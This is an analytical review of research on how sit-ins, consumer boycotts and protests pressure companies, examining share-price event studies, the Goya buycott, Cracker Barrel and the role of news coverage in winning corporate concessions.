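Luders tested the theory mainly through case studies. In *Local Struggles* (2010), Luders chose targets that faced costs of different sizes and used internal documents, interviews and newspaper reports to trace how they weighed those costs. Such evidence can show that managers thought about costs before they decided. But a researcher who already knows that a firm refused may infer that its managers must have expected conceding to be expensive. If researchers can always make that inference, no outcome can count against the theory.

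Using actual costs wouldn't solve this. With hindsight, many southern stores had low concession costs, so the theory would predict that they gave in quickly, yet they held out for months or years. The theory depends on the costs managers expected, and the best evidence for those is often what managers said, which may have been a bargaining move. Harris may have sincerely believed that serving the students would ruin the store, but that claim was also a convenient excuse for turning them away.

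It can also be unclear which type a company belongs to. The Census Bureau says Woolworth's "stubbornly refused" for more than five months, which sounds like a resister. Alston's account describes talks and an order to integrate that took months to carry out, which sounds more like a vacillator. Luders doesn't specify how large a cost has to be to count as high. And because a vacillator can negotiate, make small concessions and repress protest, almost any response short of full surrender or total refusal would fit that type.

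The Northern Irish case is a fairer test because Turner and De Fazio could read the minutes of meetings held before the government announced its reforms. Most ministers behaved as the theory predicts. The exception was William Craig, the home affairs minister, who faced the same pressures but opposed the movement throughout and lost his job as a result. In the bargaining model, he would count as recalcitrant.

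Turner and De Fazio propose adding emotional and ideological costs to the theory. The theory would then fit Craig's case, but it would be harder to refute, since any stubborn refusal could be attributed to high ideological costs. They also acknowledge another reading, in which Craig was pursuing power all along and later found it as a leader of hardline loyalists. But if both losing office and gaining a following can count as self-interest, the theory can explain Craig's conduct only after the fact.

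*Protest Campaigns and Movement Success* (Biggs and Andrews, 2015) avoids much of this problem by measuring the likely causes before the outcome. It covers 334 cities in the South and neighbouring border states, 66 of which had sit-ins between 1 February and 14 April 1960. None of the cities had desegregated its lunch counters by the end of that period, but 90 had done so by the end of 1961.

The researchers adjusted for the strength of local civil rights organisations, politics, the economy and other factors that might lead to both protest and desegregation. After these adjustments, a sit-in multiplied the odds of desegregation by about five. That would raise a city's chance of desegregating from 20% to about 55%, for example. The estimate held up when they compared cities only with others in the same state, though some unmeasured difference between cities could still account for part of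 it.

Cities with an organised white opposition group, such as a White Citizens' Council, had odds of desegregating by the end of 1960 that were about five-sixths lower. Luders would expect this effect from a higher concession cost. When the researchers used a second list of desegregated cities, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Their measures of how vulnerable local businesses were predicted desegregation less well. Luders expected branches of national companies to be easier to pressure, but cities with more workers in large national corporations were no more likely to desegregate. A larger retail sector made a clear difference in only one of the two lists. Neither result is strong evidence against the theory, because the measures are crude. The measure for national corporations counts factory workers, not employees of chain stores like Woolworth's.

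The study is evidence that both costs matter, but it can't distinguish Luders's theory from the simpler bargaining model. Under both, protest makes concessions more likely and a costly demand makes them less likely. Only Luders's theory predicts that targets will waver when both costs are high, and Biggs and Andrews couldn't test this because they recorded only whether each city had desegregated. A proper test would define "high" and "wavering" in advance, estimate the costs from documents written before the decision, and have people who did not know the outcome classify each firm. Such a test could refute the theory, which is mostly a useful description when applied after the fact.

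Biggs and Andrews expect disruptive protest to achieve less when few people see it or when the target doesn't depend on the movement's supporters. The lunch counters they studied were in busy shopping districts, belonged to stores that already relied partly on Black customers, and faced a wave of protest across the region.

### What boycotts do to sales

A sit-in can keep customers away whether or not they agree with it, but a consumer boycott has to persuade them and often fails. King told the Institute for Policy Research that the typical boycott has little effect on sales revenue. People who denounce a company often keep buying from it out of habit, and the people boycotting it may never have been customers, as in King's example of animal rights activists boycotting KFC.

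A boycott can also prompt the company's supporters to buy more, which is sometimes called a "buycott". In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, a US company that sells Latin American foods, praised President Trump at the White House. Many Latino leaders called for a boycott, but Trump's supporters urged people to buy Goya products. Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu examined the shopping records of 33,486 households that bought Goya at least once in 2019 or 2020.

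Goya's sales rose by 22% over the next two weeks, and by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company’s Bottom Line?* (2023). About 17% of the people who bought Goya in those two weeks had never bought it before. Latino customers did not reduce their purchases. The researchers allowed for seasonal patterns, price changes and the longer-term rise in sales during the pandemic. After three weeks, they could no longer detect any increase.

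Both the news coverage and the company gave a badly misleading picture of the boycott. More than 1,500 stories had Goya in the headline, but only 18 mentioned the buycott. Goya's chief executive claimed that sales had risen by 1,000%.

One reason is that far more people could join the buycott than the boycott. Only about 7% of US households regularly bought Goya, so the other 93% had few purchases to withhold but could easily buy a can of beans. Some Goya products, such as its adobo seasoning, also have no close substitute. The publicity may also have worked partly as advertising, in which case some new customers were not making a political point.

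The Goya result may not hold for every product. Tuchman expects effects to last longer for products that other people can see, such as clothes and cars, because the purchase reflects on the owner. Buycotts may also be weaker for expensive goods, since few people will buy a car to support its maker. Boycotts do sometimes cut sales sharply, as at Shell's German petrol stations in 1995. The Goya study is good evidence, though from only one case, that a loud boycott can fail to reduce sales.

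The duration of a fall in sales matters as much as its initial size. If Goya's sales had dropped by 22% for two weeks instead of rising, the company would have lost less than 1% of a normal year's sales, whereas the Greensboro Woolworth's lost about 20%. Managers who expect a boycott to fade must also compare a temporary loss with what may be a permanent concession. A boycott that costs $3 million and then ends is cheaper than a concession that reduces profits by $1 million a year for more than three years (ignoring interest).

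### When lost sales fail to win a concession

Lost sales are a disruption cost, but they aren't enough to predict whether a firm will give in. Harris's store lost customers for months before it served the students. Stores in Little Rock and Tallahassee stayed segregated through 1961 despite strong local movements and considerable protest, while stores in Orlando and Fredericksburg desegregated with little local protest. Biggs and Andrews suggest that protests in neighbouring cities explain some of the difference.

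It isn't clear what Goya could have conceded. The company could have apologised for its chief executive's remarks or replaced him, but neither would have undone them. A campaign against a continuing practice gives managers a clearer way to end the damage.

Firms can also concede without losing many sales. About a quarter of the boycotts in the published samples won something, even though the typical boycott barely affects revenue. These might be the few boycotts that did hurt sales, but King finds that media attention predicts success better than the number of consumers a boycott mobilises, which suggests that managers are often responding to something other than lost revenue.

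### Lost political access

Disruption can also weaken a company's position with politicians. *Blacklisted Benefactors* (McDonnell and Werner, 2015) studied donations to US politicians from companies' political action committees, the funds companies set up to support candidates. Politicians received less from boycotted firms than from others, and returned a larger share of it.

McDonnell and Werner argue that politicians fear being associated with an unpopular company. After the US securities regulator sued Goldman Sachs for allegedly deceiving investors, for example, opponents challenged politicians to return money they had taken from the bank. A company that expects this may stop offering money in order to avoid a public rejection.

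The refunds are stronger evidence than the cuts in donations, because a firm might cut its donations for many reasons, including a tighter budget, but a refund is the politician's decision. Candidates need money and usually hate to return it. The measured effect may be too small, because firms that expected a refusal had probably held back some donations that politicians would have returned.

It is less certain that the boycotts themselves caused the refunds. Whatever provoked a boycott could also have frightened politicians directly. In the Goldman Sachs case, for example, the trigger was a lawsuit. Smaller donations also do not necessarily mean less influence, because a firm could still send lobbyists or work through a trade association, which would attract less attention.

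Protest may affect official decisions as well as donations. McDonnell and Werner cite a 2013 study by Hiatt and Park, who found that US regulators were less likely to approve genetically modified plants that had attracted protests. For a company whose products need government approval, a refusal could cost far more than a brief fall in sales.

Losing political access might also make a firm more willing to concede, because in Lyon and Maxwell's model, resistance depends on the prospect of lobbying against a future law. But McDonnell and Werner did not test this, and a firm that politicians avoid could still refuse the activists' demand.

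## How share prices react to protests and boycotts

A campaign that barely affects sales can still hurt a company's owners by lowering its share price. The price reflects what investors expect the company to earn, so it can fall on the day a protest makes the news, long before any lost sales show up in the accounts. Managers often own shares, and boards judge them partly by the share price. If protests reliably lower it, activists have leverage even when customers don't change what they buy.

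### The event study

Share prices also move for reasons that have nothing to do with activists. An event study tries to separate the two by comparing a share's return around an event with the return expected from the market's movement. For each day,

abnormal return = R − (α + βM)

where R is the share's return, M is the market's return, β is how strongly the share normally moves with the market, and α is its usual return on a day when the market is flat. Researchers estimate α and β from an earlier period, often most of the preceding year.

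Suppose α is zero, β is 1.2, and on the day of a protest the market rises 1% while the share falls 0.5%. The expected return is 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −0.5% − 1.2% = −1.7%, more than three times the share's actual fall.

The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days, called the event window. If the next day's abnormal return is +0.6%, the two-day total is −1.1%. Researchers average this total across many firms, hoping that unrelated good and bad news will cancel out. The result can depend on which window they choose.

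### King and Soule's 342 protests

In 2007 Brayden King and Sarah Soule published an event study of protests against US companies between 1962 and 1990. Research assistants had collected the data by going through the daily editions of the *New York Times*. King and Soule kept protests that took place in public, involved more than one person and targeted a company with available share prices. If a company faced more than one protest in a month, they counted only the first.

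This left 342 protests about 45 issues, most often labour (67), nuclear safety (38) and discrimination against African Americans (25). The labour protests did not include strikes or other union events. In one labour protest in 1986, 200 school students in Austin, Minnesota, walked out of class to support strikers at the food company Hormel.

King and Soule argued that investors learn from a protest that customers, workers or neighbours are unhappier than they had seemed, even though protesters mostly act on public information, which the share price should already reflect. Their example is a nuclear power station planned at Shoreham, New York. The public favoured it at first, but after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, protesters shifted the debate from energy to safety. Costs escalated, and the company eventually abandoned the project.

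The average cumulative abnormal returns were negative in every window:

| Event window | All 342 protests | 274 protests with no other major company news |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days before to 5 days after | −1.03% | −0.40% |
| 5 days before to 5 days after | −0.49% | −0.24% |
| The day before and the day itself | −0.27% | −0.30% |

Excluding the 68 protests that coincided with events such as layoffs, lawsuits and earnings announcements reduces the average fall over 26 days from 1.03% to 0.40%. King and Soule describe the returns in the smaller sample as only "slightly smaller", but the two averages imply that shares in the excluded cases fell by about 3.6% on average and account for about two-thirds of the total fall in the full sample. The 1.03% figure therefore mostly reflects companies whose shares were falling for several reasons. The 0.40% figure is a better estimate of the effect of a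 protest, and the protest is a more plausible cause of this smaller fall because three-quarters of it came on the day of the protest and the day before.

BYU News' *BYU study* puts the fall in share price from a protest at 0.4 to 1.0% and quotes King as saying that company takeovers have a negative effect about 1.4 times as large. His comparison appears to use the 1% figure. At 0.4%, a protest's effect would be less than 30% of a takeover's.

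The statistical evidence for the smaller figure is borderline. King and Soule mark it as significant at the 5% level in a two-tailed test, but their test statistic of −1.90 just misses the usual cutoff of −1.96. The result is significant in a one-tailed test, which is defensible because they had predicted a fall.

Individual 26-day returns also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points in the sample used for the next analysis. If returns followed a bell curve with that spread and an average of −0.4%, the shares of about 48% of the targets would have done better than expected. A manager could therefore rarely have told from the share price whether the protest had affected it.

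### Which protests hurt most

King and Soule then examined what affected the 26-day return, using the 255 protests with complete financial data and no overlapping company news. Returns were about 4 percentage points lower for protests about labour issues and about 5.5 points lower for protests about consumer issues. They attribute this to investors worrying more when workers or customers seem dissatisfied, because a firm cannot operate without them. Returns were also lower for protests that lasted several days.

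Each extra paragraph in a *New York Times* article was associated with a further fall of 0.1 percentage points in the company's share price. At that rate, the median article, with eight paragraphs, would correspond to a fall of 0.8 points. The longest, with 202, would correspond to a fall of about 20 points, so the relationship presumably weakens for very long articles.

BYU News presents this as evidence that editors' decisions determine how far a share price falls. But editors give more space to serious grievances, and investors might react to a grievance's seriousness without reading the article. King and Soule adjusted for the size and duration of the protest, but not for how badly the company had behaved.

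Their more recent example has a similar problem. In April 2006, Mohawk protesters blocked freight trains in southern Ontario over a land dispute. The *New York Times* gave the story 13 paragraphs, and by the end of the next trading day the railway's shares were 5.8% below their expected return. Coverage of that length would account for only 1.3 points of the gap. Blocking trains also costs a railway money, whether or not anyone reports it.

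Share prices fell less when the company had received heavy media coverage in the previous year. This supports the idea that investors react to new information, since they have less to learn about a company that is often in the news. Strong cash flow did not detectably reduce the fall.

The number of protesters, the number of sponsoring organisations and an accompanying boycott made no statistically significant difference to the fall in share price. King takes the boycott result as a sign that investors care more about perceptions than immediate financial damage. That is a lot to infer when only about 18 of the 255 protests (7%) came with a boycott. The estimate is so imprecise that a boycott could have deepened the fall by 2 points or reduced it by more than 6.

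### Cracker Barrel

King and Soule illustrate their argument with the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel. In January 1991 the company told managers to dismiss employees who failed "to demonstrate normal heterosexual values". Its shares fell 26% below their expected return that month. King and Soule say this fall and later shareholder resolutions made the executives reconsider.

The order of events doesn't fit that account very well. According to New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Cracker Barrel Boycotts*, the company announced at the end of February that it had rethought the policy. Activists called a national boycott only after that announcement, which they found inadequate because it neither reinstated anyone nor ruled out discrimination. They picketed restaurants for the rest of the year and held "sip-ins", occupying tables for hours over a single cup of coffee.

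The 26% fall in January therefore came before almost all of the protest. *Bias is Bad for Business* (Greer, 2017) dates one critical editorial, by the activist Carl Owens in a local gay newspaper, to that month. But the policy itself or some unrelated news is more likely than one editorial to have caused a fall that large.

The boycott that followed seems to have done little financial harm. In March the chief executive, Dan Evins, told New York City's comptroller that sales had not suffered. Evins had an obvious reason to say so, but *CBRL Group, Inc*, a history of the company, records that profits rose by 50% in 1991. The Nation's *A Win at Cracker Barrel* found no clear effect in ten years of earnings.

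Shareholders kept up the pressure for much longer. The comptroller, who managed a pension fund with about $3 million of Cracker Barrel stock, asked the company to ban discrimination based on sexual orientation. Owens urged gay men and lesbians to buy one share each, partly so that the company would have to mail them one-cent dividends. The first resolution won 15.6% of the vote (Los Angeles Times, *15.6% of Cracker Barrel Investors Back First Shareholders Resolution for Gay Rights*). In 2002 a later resolution won 58%, and the board changed the policy.

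The fall in the share price may have hastened the partial retreat of February 1991. The main concession came 11 years later, after the street protests had largely stopped. Investors' votes explain that concession much better than one month's fall in the share price does.

### Event studies of boycotts

King and Soule's null result on boycotts concerns only whether a boycott makes a protest more damaging. Researchers who have studied boycotts directly disagree about whether they lower or raise share prices. In 1986 Stephen Pruitt and Monroe Friedman found that share prices fell after the announcement of 21 consumer boycotts. White and Kare, in *The Impact Of Consumer Boycotts On The Stock Prices Of Target Firms*, also found that prices fell after announcements, and that they rose when boycotts ended.

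In *The Impact of Union-Sponsored Boycotts on the Stock Prices of Target Firms*, Pruitt, Wei and White (1988) examined 16 boycotts called by unions between 1973 and 1986. The targets' shares lost an average of 2.33% from four days before the announcement to five days after it, or almost $40 million for a company of average size in the sample. Over the next 15 trading days, the shares gained 2.02%, recovering nearly all of the loss. Pruitt and colleagues concluded that investors did not expect lasting damage.

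They also published the average return for each day, so one can work out what they would have found with other windows:

| Event window | Average cumulative abnormal return |
|---|---|
| 4 days before to 5 days after | −2.33% |
| 5 days before to 5 days after | −1.84% |
| 20 days before to 5 days after | −0.50% |
| The day before and the day itself | +0.21% |
| 20 days before to 20 days after | +1.52% |

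The same 16 boycotts can appear to have cost shareholders more than 2% or to have earned them 1.5%, depending on which days are counted. Pruitt and colleagues started their ten-day window immediately after the cumulative return peaked, which makes the fall look as large as possible. They give no reason for starting there.

About two-thirds of the ten-day fall also came before the announcement. King and Soule defend early windows by arguing that activists often announce protests in advance and that news leaks. That is reasonable, but an early window also includes investors' reactions to whatever provoked the campaign. If a union calls a boycott during a bitter labour dispute, investors may be reacting to the dispute.

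In 1997, Koku, Akhigbe and Springer found that the value of targeted firms rose by an average of 0.76% on the day that news of a boycott became public, according to Breitinger's 2010 review, *The Impact of Critical Allegations on Corporate Reputation*. Breitinger calls the results of this research inconclusive. A gain could mean that investors had feared something worse.

A boycott may also attract the company's supporters, as happened at Goya. *Consuming Values* (2026) finds that when firms take sides on controversial issues, some customers leave while others buy more. It suggests that the balance between these two groups may explain why earlier studies of boycotts disagree. If so, averaging across boycotts hides their most important difference, which is how many potential customers are on each side.

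### Newer estimates

Koku (2012), in *On the effectiveness of consumer boycotts organized through the internet*, found no significant share price reaction to boycotts that individuals had launched on the internet. Such boycotts are easy to start and many of them probably attracted few participants, so the result is weak evidence about how much a popular one could achieve.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *The Effectiveness of a Social Media-Based Boycott and Social Media Marketing Capabilities*, studied a boycott that did become popular. On 11 October 2016, activists published a list of shops that sold Trump family products and called for a boycott of those shops. Three days later, they introduced the hashtag #GrabYourWallet on Twitter. Wang and Liu found that the share prices of 13 listed retailers showed no effect in the first three days, fell 1.35% over the next three, and barely changed in the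 five after that. They conclude that the hashtag gave the boycott the attention it needed.

The evidence is weak, although the timing fits. Wang and Liu chose their windows after looking at the data, which makes it easier to find a significant result by chance. All 13 companies were retailers facing the same boycott on the same dates, so a few days of bad news for retailers in general would have produced the same pattern. A study of many boycotts on different dates would be less vulnerable to this second problem.

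*ESG Reputation Risk Matters* (2023) examines bad news about companies' environmental, social or governance record that spread on social media. Shares fell by an average of 0.29% on the day. They also fell when the study classed the event as "stakeholder opposition", the category nearest to activism. The 0.29% average is very close to King and Soule's two-day estimate of 0.30%, even though the two studies cover different decades and different kinds of event. Some other estimates are larger. For example, the Kellogg School of Management reported that King's later boycott study found a fall of nearly 1% for each day of national print coverage.

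Activism might also affect a company more slowly, by changing how risky it looks. Ion Bogdan Vasi and Brayden King tested this in 2012 with data on environmental activism against US firms from 2004 to 2008. They distinguished secondary stakeholders, such as protest groups, from primary stakeholders, such as shareholders, who have a formal claim on the firm. Activism by primary stakeholders raised a firm's perceived environmental risk, the belief that its practices could lead to an environmental failure that causes financial losses. Firms with higher perceived risk also had worse financial performance.

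Studying this path from activism to performance avoids having to choose a window of a few days, but it makes other explanations harder to rule out. For example, shareholders may file environmental proposals at companies that really are becoming riskier. The finding does fit the Cracker Barrel case, where outsiders gained influence by becoming shareholders and winning over existing ones.

### From a falling price to a concession

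A fall in the share price does not necessarily give activists leverage, even if they certainly caused it. A share price reflects what investors expect, including how the company will respond. If granting a demand would cost a company 1% of its value and investors are sure it will give in, the shares fall by 1% when the demand becomes public. That fall measures the cost of conceding, not how much the activists could have harmed the company if it had refused.

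In Baron and Diermeier's basic model, the activist group sets its demand so that a responsive firm loses as much by conceding as by refusing. The shares would then fall when investors learned of the demand, and stay down whatever the managers decided. Managers' incentive to concede is the difference between the share price if they concede and the price if they refuse, which an event study of the announcement can't measure.

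White and Kare's finding on the end of boycotts is more relevant, because if shares rise when a boycott ends, managers can gain by settling. But some boycotts end because the activists give up, and a rise after that rewards the company for holding out.

The typical fall in share price is also small, which limits the pressure on a company. For a company worth $1.7 billion, roughly the average in the union study, a fall of 0.4% is about $7 million. Avoiding that loss might justify withdrawing an advertisement, but not giving up a profitable line of business. The price may recover within a few weeks, as it did after the union boycotts.

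Cracker Barrel's more recent troubles show how quickly investors can change their minds. The chain faced a public backlash over a new logo in 2025. Restaurant Business' *Cracker Barrel's logo controversy recovery strategy is working better than expected* reports that its shares rose by more than 30% in 2026 after it released results. Sales at existing restaurants had fallen by 2.6% and customer visits by 6.7%, but investors had expected worse.

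Researchers have mostly studied falls in share prices separately from company concessions. Makarem and Jae (2016), for example, cite Pruitt and Friedman for the claim that boycotts lower share prices and a separate 1995 study for the claim that they change company policy. King and Soule left it to future research to examine how lower returns affect managers' decisions. Wang and Liu note that many of the retailers on the #GrabYourWallet list later dropped Trump products, but they did not check whether the retailers whose shares had fallen furthest were more likely to drop them.

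A direct test of whether falling share prices make companies concede would compare similar demands on similar companies, measure each price fall before the company responded, and check whether larger falls led to more concessions. It would also have to separate the effect of the price from that of news coverage, because a front-page story can both frighten investors and embarrass managers. None of the event studies described here does this. They are evidence that some protests briefly worry investors, but only indirect evidence that this worry makes companies give in.

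## Media attention and the odds of a concession

News coverage helps predict whether a boycotted company will concede, but the fall in its share price apparently does not. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) compared boycotted companies that gave in with those that held out, using five national newspapers' reports of boycotts against listed US companies between 1990 and 2005. The count of 53 conceding firms out of 144 comes from this study.

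The political mediation model holds that social movements rarely influence governments through their own strength alone, and also need favourable circumstances. King adapted the model to companies. He predicted that a firm would be more likely to concede if a boycott got a lot of media coverage, or if the firm's own sales or reputation had recently declined. He also predicted that coverage would matter more after such a decline.

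As predicted, boycotts with heavy media coverage won concessions more often, and coverage made more difference when the firm's reputation had already been declining.

Accounts of the study differ on whether falling sales helped boycotts succeed. The paper's abstract includes sales among the predictions but reports a result only for reputation. The Kellogg School summary that NewsOne quotes says earlier falls in sales made no statistically significant difference, even when the boycott got coverage. However, a summary of King's study in an online bibliography of civil resistance research lists declining sales as a factor that helped. Whoever wrote it probably mistook a prediction for a finding. With only 144 firms, the study could still have missed a modest effect of sales.

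King's explanation is that managers see a boycott mainly as a threat to reputation, and those whose company's image is already slipping are keen to prevent further damage. Later descriptions blur the difference between a falling reputation and a low one, although a company that never had a good reputation has less to protect. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* describes firms with weak reputations as the most susceptible. TriplePundit (2017) quotes King as saying that the best targets are "companies with good reputations that are on the decline", which is closer to what he found in 2008.

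### How much difference coverage makes

King's 2011 study includes a similar analysis of 177 targets from the same newspapers and years. King counted a concession only if, within six months, the company publicly acknowledged the boycotters' concerns and promised to meet their demands. In the study's probit model, which converts a weighted score for each case into a probability, each newspaper report raises the score by 0.07. If a firm had a 25% chance of conceding, one more report would raise that chance to about 27%, and six would raise it to 40%.

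These figures are uncertain because the published results contain at least one error. The paper reports log-likelihoods, which measure how well a model fits (higher is better), of −715 and −809. A model that gave every firm a 50% chance of conceding would have a log-likelihood of about −123 on 177 cases, and a fitted probit can't do worse than that. The standard errors also look too small for a probit with so few cases. They would make more sense if the coefficients were direct changes in probability, in which case each report would add seven percentage points to the chance of a concession instead of two. The study is therefore better evidence that coverage is associated with concessions than of how strong the association is.

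King's estimate for the effect of a falling share price is 0.10, with a standard error of 0.06, whether or not the model includes media coverage. Adding coverage only moves the estimate from just inside the threshold for statistical significance to just outside it. This is weak evidence for King's conclusion that the effect becomes negligible once coverage is included, which would suggest that falling prices and coverage overlap.

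The odds of a concession did not depend on whether the coverage was favourable or hostile to the company. King suggests that any report about a boycott is bad for the target, since even a sympathetic article repeats the accusation.

Support from a public figure also raised the odds of a concession, even after King adjusted for media coverage. It is less clear whether formal organisation helps. The Kellogg School of Management told journalists that larger and more organised groups are more likely to succeed, but small formal organisations did worst, and informal groups did about as well as medium-sized organisations.

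Firms were less likely to concede when activists boycotted them together with other firms, so the gap between King's two concession rates, 37% and 25%, is less likely to have come from a few boycotts that each won concessions from many firms. King's profile at the Scholars Strategy Network also applies the 25% to firms, although *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (King 2021) applies it to boycotts.

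### Market disruption and mediated disruption

The main purpose of the 2011 study was to find out what makes a boycott damaging. King distinguishes two kinds of damage. Market disruption is harm to a firm's ability to gain or use resources such as sales and capital. Mediated disruption is harm to its image spread through third parties, mainly the news media. The empty seats at the Greensboro lunch counter were market disruption, and the stories linking StarKist tuna to dead dolphins were mediated disruption.

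King measured market disruption by the firm's abnormal stock return on the day activists announced the boycott and the day after. He measured mediated disruption by counting articles about the boycott after the announcement, until the firm conceded or six months had passed.

The average target's shares fell 0.46% over the two days. The firm's size, spare cash and reputation affected how far shares fell, but none of the boycott's own traits had a detectable effect, including the sponsor's size, a public demonstration or a celebrity's support.

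For demonstrations, the estimate is a further fall of 0.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from a further fall of about 3 points to a gain of more than 1. An effect several times larger than the average fall could have gone undetected, so the lack of a clear effect does not show that the boycott's traits are irrelevant to investors.

The same traits were much better at predicting coverage:

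| Trait | Rate of further coverage | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation with 4,000 or more members | More than 10 times | Informal group |
| Organisation with 400 to 3,999 members | About 5 times | Informal group |
| Organisation with 50 to 399 members | About 4 times | Informal group |
| Celebrity support | 3.9 times | No celebrity support |
| Public demonstration | 2.2 times | No demonstration |
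| Target in the top reputation tier | 4.4 times | Unranked target |

The reputation tiers come from *Fortune* magazine's list of most admired companies. King's model multiplies the expected number of articles by e^b, where b is a trait's coefficient. The figure for demonstrations uses that formula with a coefficient of 0.79. That result became statistically significant only after King adjusted for the firm's traits.

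Some of King's other multiples do not match the coefficients in his full model, which imply multiples of 5.5 for celebrity support and 3.7 for the top reputation tier. The margins of error are wide, with a plausible range of about 1.5 to 9 for the top tier. The differences between large, medium and small organisations could be due to chance, although all three clearly did better than informal groups.

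These multiples apply to very small numbers of articles. Targets got an average of 0.59 further articles in the five newspapers, which means at least 41% of them got none. No target got more than six.

### How coverage and share prices feed each other

King then found that the more articles had already appeared, the more the share price fell when another came out. He puts the extra fall at 0.63 percentage points for each earlier article, while his regressions give between 0.49 and 0.70. Using the 0.63 figure, the return would be about 2.5 points lower for a fifth article than for a first.

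The Kellogg School's press release misinterpreted this as an average fall of 0.7% for each day of national coverage. With other factors at their averages, each further day of coverage was associated with a rise of 0.37%. Further falls appeared only as the number of articles grew.

Evidence for an effect in the other direction, from share price to coverage, is weaker. A share price that was one percentage point lower after the announcement was associated with about 10% more coverage, but if there were no real relationship, one this strong would still appear by chance about 8% of the time.

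Investors might be reacting to the prospect of a long dispute rather than to the coverage itself. King tested this by adding each firm's estimated probability of conceding to the analysis, and found that it made no significant difference. But the test can't rule out this explanation, because the estimated effect is so imprecise that a firm certain to concede could have had a return 4 points higher or lower than one certain to refuse.

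A 1997 boycott of Disney illustrates how media attention might help win a concession. The National Hispanic Media Coalition, which had over a million members, accused the company of a poor record in hiring Latino executives. Local politicians, including a Los Angeles County supervisor, backed the boycott, and all five newspapers covered it. Disney's sales stayed strong, but its shares fell 3.48% below their expected level. The company eventually announced that it would promote eight Latinos to top executive positions, and the coalition ended the boycott.

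King contrasts this with a 2000 boycott of the Italian fashion company Benetton over advertisements featuring death row prisoners. The National Organization of Parents of Murdered Children, a grassroots group, could not keep the story in the news, and King judges that the brand suffered almost no harm. He chose both cases to illustrate his findings, so neither case tests those findings.

### Whether coverage causes concessions

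Newspapers may give more space to campaigns that would have won anyway. A serious, well-documented grievance makes a better story and is harder for a company to defend against. In the Disney case, executives may have acted because the complaint was fair or because local politicians supported it. King adjusted his analysis of concessions for the boycott's broad subject and the company's size and reputation, but not for how often the company was usually in the news or how strong the accusation was.

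Journalists may also be drawn to campaigns that are already succeeding. King stopped counting articles once a firm conceded, which excludes reports of the victory. The count still includes articles from the weeks before, when a company might attract coverage by negotiating or hinting at a change of policy.

The same counting rule also creates an error in the opposite direction. A company that concedes after two weeks has only two weeks to attract articles, whereas one that refuses has six months. Even if both boycotts attract stories at the same rate, the company that refuses will have more on record, so coverage will seem to make companies more stubborn. King found a positive relationship despite this, which suggests that the true link between coverage and concessions may be stronger than his estimate.

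King checked whether activists' choice of which firms to boycott affected his results on share prices and coverage. He used the 500 largest US public companies for comparison and found little change. He reports no such check for concessions. The more serious problem here is that editors choose which boycotts to keep covering, and such a check would not address that.

Newspapers differ widely in which protests they cover. The *Wall Street Journal* covered 6% of the protests that the *New York Times* covered between 1962 and 1990, and the *Washington Post* covered less than 10%, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *To the Ramparts*. King and Soule used the same *Times*-covered protests in their event study. Iqbal argues in *Corporate Sociopolitical Activism and Media Organizations* that outlets look for company stories that fit their audience's political leanings. If so, coverage may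 reflect how well a grievance suits an outlet's readers as well as how serious it is.

Some of the variation in media coverage could help researchers test whether coverage causes concessions. A boycott that begins on the day of an earthquake or an election will probably get less coverage than an identical one in a quiet week, for reasons unrelated to the grievance or the company. If firms conceded less often to boycotts that began on crowded news days, the evidence that coverage causes concessions would be much stronger. King's studies don't use such comparisons.

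Other research is consistent with his account but does not settle the matter. *Social Protest and Corporate Change* (2016) examined activist campaigns against companies in the 1990s and early 2000s using qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that tend to precede an outcome. Its results support the idea that movements influence companies through third parties and favourable circumstances. But with this method it is just as easy as with regression to mistake the effect of a newsworthy grievance for an effect of news coverage.

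In Fortune (2016), boycott researchers wrote that boycotts can reduce a company's government contracts as well as its share price, especially when the boycotts get a lot of media coverage. Officials who award contracts usually have no personal stake in a boycott, so it plausibly influences them through publicity. But the officials may equally be reacting to the conduct that provoked the boycott.

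Media coverage probably causes some concessions. The typical boycott barely affects sales, so many campaigns have no other obvious way to hurt the company. King also found a relationship between coverage and concessions even though his counting rule biased the results against it. But doubling a campaign's coverage would probably improve its chances less than a simple comparison of famous and obscure boycotts suggests.

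### From newspapers to social media

King's data end in 2005, before social media had a mass audience. According to Marketplace's *How consumers hold business accountable* (2017), a successful boycott used to need the backing of an organisation that could pay for advertisements and protests, but a viral tweet, hashtag or Facebook group can now get national media attention quickly and cheaply.

If so, formal organisations may have lost some of the advantage they had in King's data, while celebrities and other well-known people may have kept theirs. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, reports in *From Consumers to Culture Wars* that influential accounts play a central role in the outcome of boycotts, and that government leaders and business magnates now post in support of them. Graphika presents this as a change, but King's results suggest that famous supporters were already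 valuable when they had to reach the public through a newspaper.

The causes may also differ. Human rights were the leading concern in the 1,422 boycott tweets that Makarem and Jae analysed, while religious grievances were the most common in King's newspaper sample. Part of the difference must come from what each study counted, because one popular boycott can produce hundreds of tweets but counts only once in a list of boycotts.

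There is little evidence on how online boycotts affect share prices. Koku found that share prices did not generally react to boycotts launched on the internet, but those boycotts dated from 2004 to 2008, according to Reason's *People Are Calling for Fans to Boycott the L.A. Clippers*, so most were too early to show the effect of a viral campaign. The #GrabYourWallet study is more recent but covers only one campaign.

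Online anger also seems to change shopping habits very little. In Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?*, King describes consumers as having "an empowered voice but weak behavioral will". He and his colleagues had found from purchase records that self-described boycotters bought much the same things as before. If managers know this, social media can pressure them only through the company's reputation, as newspapers did.

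Easier access to publicity has a drawback for activists, because every campaign gets it. King told the Institute for Policy Research in 2017 that the effect of activism might be "becoming diluted", since the public can't pay attention to any one controversy for very long. The number of boycotts can grow much faster than the time people spend reading about them, which leaves less attention for the average boycott.

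Newspapers may still matter. King told Columbia Journalism Review that news coverage very possibly still shapes how investors see protests, though perhaps less strongly now that there are so many other sources. He added that bloggers got much of their material from newspapers and wire services. Newspapers also choose a few stories from thousands, so managers might learn more about a campaign's importance from a newspaper article than from a burst of posts.

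Even very heavy coverage doesn't guarantee a concession, and it can mobilize the target's supporters as well as its critics, as it did with Goya. King found that the tone of coverage makes no difference, but that finding comes from a period when such counter-campaigns were probably less common, so it may no longer hold.

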